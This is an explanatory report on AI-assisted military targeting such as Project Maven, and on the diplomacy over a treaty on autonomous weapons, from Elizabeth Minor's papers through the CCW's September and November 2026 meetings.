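US forces in Somalia also received Maven in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm there rose after the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI automatically makes strikes more precise. It doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it and other changes in the campaign could have contributed.

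The main military argument for such systems is speed. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the US campaign against Iran from weeks to hours. Faster coordination could give officers more time to examine each target, or it could simply produce more targets. Congress may not know which has happened. The committee's chair, Mike Rogers, said that lawmakers could not tell whether a person always took part in approving strikes (NOTUS, *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

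A bill from July 2026 tries to address this. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, though cursory approval might satisfy that requirement. The bill would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, which is probably a better protection against automation bias than training alone. But that source would have to help establish whether the target is a fighter. The officers Abraham described reportedly checked for themselves whether the target was a man, which was almost no evidence that he was a fighter.

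### Would a treaty cover it?

The 2021 paper's requirements for human control apply to software that suggests targets, at least when an operator then uses a weapon against those targets. The reported practice in Gaza would not meet these requirements because the officers, though formally in the loop, lacked the time to make a meaningful decision.

A treaty that used the Red Cross definition would probably not cover such software on its own, because a person intervenes between the suggestion and the strike. The UN also handles autonomous weapons separately from other military uses of AI. The expert group in Geneva deals with the weapons, while the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views on the other uses. According to Bruun and colleagues, the resulting report, from June 2025, lists shorter time for targeting decisions among the main dangers. The Assembly then scheduled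 three days of informal exchanges for June 2026.

Minor largely accepts this separation and wants a treaty on autonomous weapons to be one part of a wider response to automation in the use of force. That keeps the treaty simpler, but an army could evade it by adding an officer who approves whatever the software proposes and then saying that the weapon was not autonomous. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count approval as human intervention only if the officer had enough time and information to refuse.

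## Why did the later papers look for a treaty outside Geneva, and what has happened since?

In January 2021, Matthew Breay Bolton and five co-authors still wanted the rules on human control to become a new CCW protocol, with other routes as a fallback. Two years later, Elizabeth Minor concluded in *Laws for LAWS* that the CCW could not produce a meaningful agreement on autonomous weapons in the foreseeable future, even a non-binding one. *Code and Conflict*, from 2025, says that states that want a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere.

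The meetings of 2022 explain much of this change. The GGE chair's draft report reflected how many states now favoured prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. The group did not adopt it, and when the CCW's members met later that year, they could not agree even to mention the idea. Germany and Switzerland were among the many states that regretted this. Minor put most of the blame on Russia, which had blocked language on points of broad agreement.

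### Minor's case for leaving Geneva

Minor starts from the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control, and would regulate the rest. Countries that otherwise disagree have supported versions of this. In 2022 Chile and Mexico proposed it as the structure of a treaty, China suggested separating weapons to prohibit from weapons to regulate, and the United States and five allies accepted that weapons are prohibited if no army could use them lawfully. At the UN General Assembly that October, 70 states backed an Austrian-led statement that described the approach.

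This agreement commits states to less than it appears to. Any government can accept a ban on weapons that no army could use lawfully, because using them is already illegal. The main dispute is over which weapons those are, and Minor admits that states disagree about this.

Only a few states oppose binding rules, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have exploited this rule.

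Minor therefore wants willing states to negotiate without the others, either under a General Assembly mandate or in a process of their own. Any government could convene such a process and write the first draft. The process should have a deadline and no veto. The treaty would give governments a standard by which to judge the armies of states that stayed out, and states could hardly ignore it in later CCW talks. Without a treaty, Minor argues, the few states with the most advanced weapons will largely set the norms through their practice.

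### How many states want a treaty?

By early 2023, 86 states had spoken in favour of a binding treaty and 11 against, while 36 had taken no clear position. About 60 of the UN's 193 members had apparently not spoken on the question. By spring 2025, the number in favour had passed 120. Minor took these figures from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. They count governments' public statements, which don't commit those governments to joining a treaty.

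Regional conferences in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone added to the support in 2023 and 2024. Many of the participating governments don't belong to the CCW or have seldom joined its discussions, which is another reason to prefer a forum open to every UN member.

In the 2025 paper, Minor sorts the states active in the debate into three groups. India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the few that reject binding rules. A much larger group, from every region, wants a treaty. The third group is in between and consists mostly of European and Asian states with military interests of their own, including Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan. They like the two-tier approach, disagree about whether to make it binding, and are wary of talks outside the GGE.

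Minor's plan depends heavily on these cautious states. If Germany, France and Japan joined a treaty, it would cover large armies and arms industries even without the United States and Russia.

### A ban on weapons that target people

Minor also wants states to consider prohibiting all autonomous weapons that target people, however well an operator supervises them. The software might reflect racism, sexism or other prejudices, and so harm some groups more than others. Like Dahlmann and Dickow, Minor objects that such a weapon reduces a person to data.

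The Red Cross has a more practical reason. It finds it hard to imagine a battle in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, since the weapons would have to spare civilians and any soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. Minor wants the ban to apply in peacetime too, which would extend it to the police.

The GGE had not discussed this ban in detail by 2025. Thirteen states and groups of states had raised the issue in submissions to the UN secretary-general, and the Caribbean Community had called for a prohibition. The idea has since gained the support of Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger. Kampmark (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, quotes their joint appeal from that August for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that behave unpredictably.

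But the ban would make a treaty harder for the cautious states to accept. An army can accept a rule that its drones may attack tanks only in a certain area and for a certain time, but a rule that no drone may ever select an enemy soldier restricts it much more. Minor wants a strict treaty with many members, and on this point the two aims conflict.

### What could a treaty do without the major military powers?

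The Dutch government has a mandate to pursue international prohibitions and regulations, but it has said that such efforts will be ineffective without the "major military powers". Minor answers that normative pressure and practical measures can restrain states that stay outside a treaty. This argument is rather general, and it is hard to see such pressure restraining Russia during a war.

A treaty could have more effect among countries that build weapons together. Drones often contain parts and software from several countries, so if members had to refuse to help anyone make a prohibited weapon, countries outside the treaty might find it more expensive to build one. The treaty would need a rule on exports and assistance to have this effect, and the two-tier approach does not automatically include one.

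The United States and states aligned with it have also objected that even informal talks in New York could undermine the CCW. Minor replies that the veto is what undermines the CCW, and suspects the critics of fearing a forum whose results they could not block. The CCW's record supports this reply. According to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Protocol V dates from 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing up unexploded munitions. Still, not everyone who prefers Geneva wants to avoid rules. Germany could reasonably want rules that Russia has also accepted, which a treaty boycotted by Russia can't provide.

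Minor cites the ban on anti-personnel landmines as a separate treaty that did the CCW no harm. States tightened the CCW's rules on mines in 1996, but many governments found them too weak and agreed on a complete ban outside the convention in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did. The ban had some influence on countries that stayed out. In 2014 the United States gave up using these mines except on the Korean peninsula, though in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine.

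Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. They announced their plans in March and April 2025, shortly before Minor's second paper appeared. Minor thought that such moves might be more about signalling than strategy, because the mines have minimal military value, but the five governments evidently disagreed. They had accepted the ban even though Russia rejected it, and they left once they thought they might have to fight Russia.

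States in the same position would have even more reason to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, because armies expect far more from these weapons than from mines. A two-tier treaty would reduce the problem, since members could keep autonomous weapons that they adequately control, whereas the mine ban covers all anti-personnel mines. A complete ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would bring much of the problem back. Most members have stayed in the landmine treaty, so the standard has not collapsed, but it has been weakest where governments most expect a war.

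### New York hands the question back

The foundation took Minor's case to diplomats when a change of forum looked possible. The General Assembly's consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025 were its first talks on autonomous weapons that included all UN members. On the second day, the foundation held a round table for people from UN missions, UN officials and selected think-tank experts. Volker Lehmann, the foundation's co-author on the 2021 paper, moderated. Minor spoke alongside Vivica Münkner, whose government was among those the new paper described as wary of talks outside the GGE. The Chatham House Rule applied, and the foundation's notice of the event does not include either speaker's remarks.

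The General Assembly has not taken over the negotiations, but its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The first passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2024 resolution, which passed by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, created the consultations in New York, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The November 2025 resolution passed by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The latest, in October 2026, had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

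Support has therefore been high from the start, but it hasn't grown. A vote in favour also doesn't mean support for a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution. Computer Weekly reported that Russia and India were among the five opponents and that China and Israel abstained. The 2025 resolution even asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That returned the question to a forum where any state can veto a decision, which no state can do in the Assembly.

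American opposition has hardened. In 2024 the United States voted for a separate resolution on military AI, but a year later it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one. The American delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

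### The September 2026 text

Meanwhile the GGE's rolling text gained supporters. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group met again in March 2026, and its chair circulated another draft in June. On 4 September, at the end of its last session, the group adopted a report containing the elements of a possible instrument. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough, because every state in the group had to agree.

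The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The definition includes "identify", as India, Japan and Singapore had wanted. It also refers to loss of life, although the majority had wanted to drop the word "lethal".

In other respects the text is broad. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with the weapon, but the final text covers components "operating together" with it. Sari argues that a distant sensor or an analysis program could therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it is capable of contributing to an attack. The word "capable" might also cover a warship's anti-missile gun, because the gun can hit crewed aircraft as well.

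Campaigners were less impressed than Sari. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the director of Stop Killer Robots accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

### The November 2026 conference

The GGE's mandate was running out, and the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what would follow. Some of the cautious states had changed their position by then. On 22 October, 50 states, including Germany, France and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Under the Irish-led plan, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and present a draft protocol that year, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United Kingdom did not join the call. France's support was a considerable change, because in 2023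 Minor had listed it among the states that explicitly rejected international legal regulation.

Russia held up the conference on the first day by objecting to its agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. Most governments wanted more than that. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That would be about three quarters of the CCW's 128 members if all 98 belonged to it.

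The most detailed account of what happened next is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. It describes a majority that kept lowering its demands. The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in brackets, which mark disputed text. A "framework protocol" appeared on Friday, though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was, and overnight it was reduced to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

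At about two on Saturday morning, an even weaker draft called for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" but left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to the verb "negotiate". Both were gone from the text by half past three.

The final text asks states to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years, and leaves its legal status open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. In remarks quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and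 which ones states can regulate. This is the two-tier approach, but the wording closest to it had disappeared from the mandate overnight.

China's position is less clear than that of Russia or the United States. It has accepted in principle that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited, but it insisted on the word "lethal" and abstained in the Assembly's first vote. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the weak result in November and does not mention China.

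### Which of Minor's predictions held?

Minor wrote in May 2025 that the CCW would not agree a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and named Russia and the United States among the states blocking one. The November conference agreed no such mandate, and both countries were among those that blocked it. The 2023 forecast that the CCW could not produce even a meaningful political agreement now looks a little too pessimistic. States had disagreed for years about how to describe the weapons, and the September report settled on a description, though many of them would have preferred a different one.

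Minor also expected that some states opposed to a treaty process might join one if the proposed text was close enough to their own policies. The October call by Germany and France suggests this was reasonable. But they asked for negotiations inside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have a veto, and they may not want a treaty that leaves out both of those countries. Even the seven states that wanted to finish a treaty within a year (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) took their proposal to the CCW.

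Minor's claim that negotiations could already succeed elsewhere therefore remains untested. Løvold now agrees with Minor that states wanting binding rules must look outside the CCW. The new mandate could make the cautious ones harder to persuade, because they can point to official talks that run until 2028.

Those two years may matter on the battlefield. In August 2026, Digi.no reported in *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* that there was still no confirmed case of a weapon choosing and attacking people on its own. But Ukraine's armed forces believe Russia now uses drones that operate independently as they approach their target. Ukrainian experts have examined the wreck of one that killed three people at a petrol station in July.
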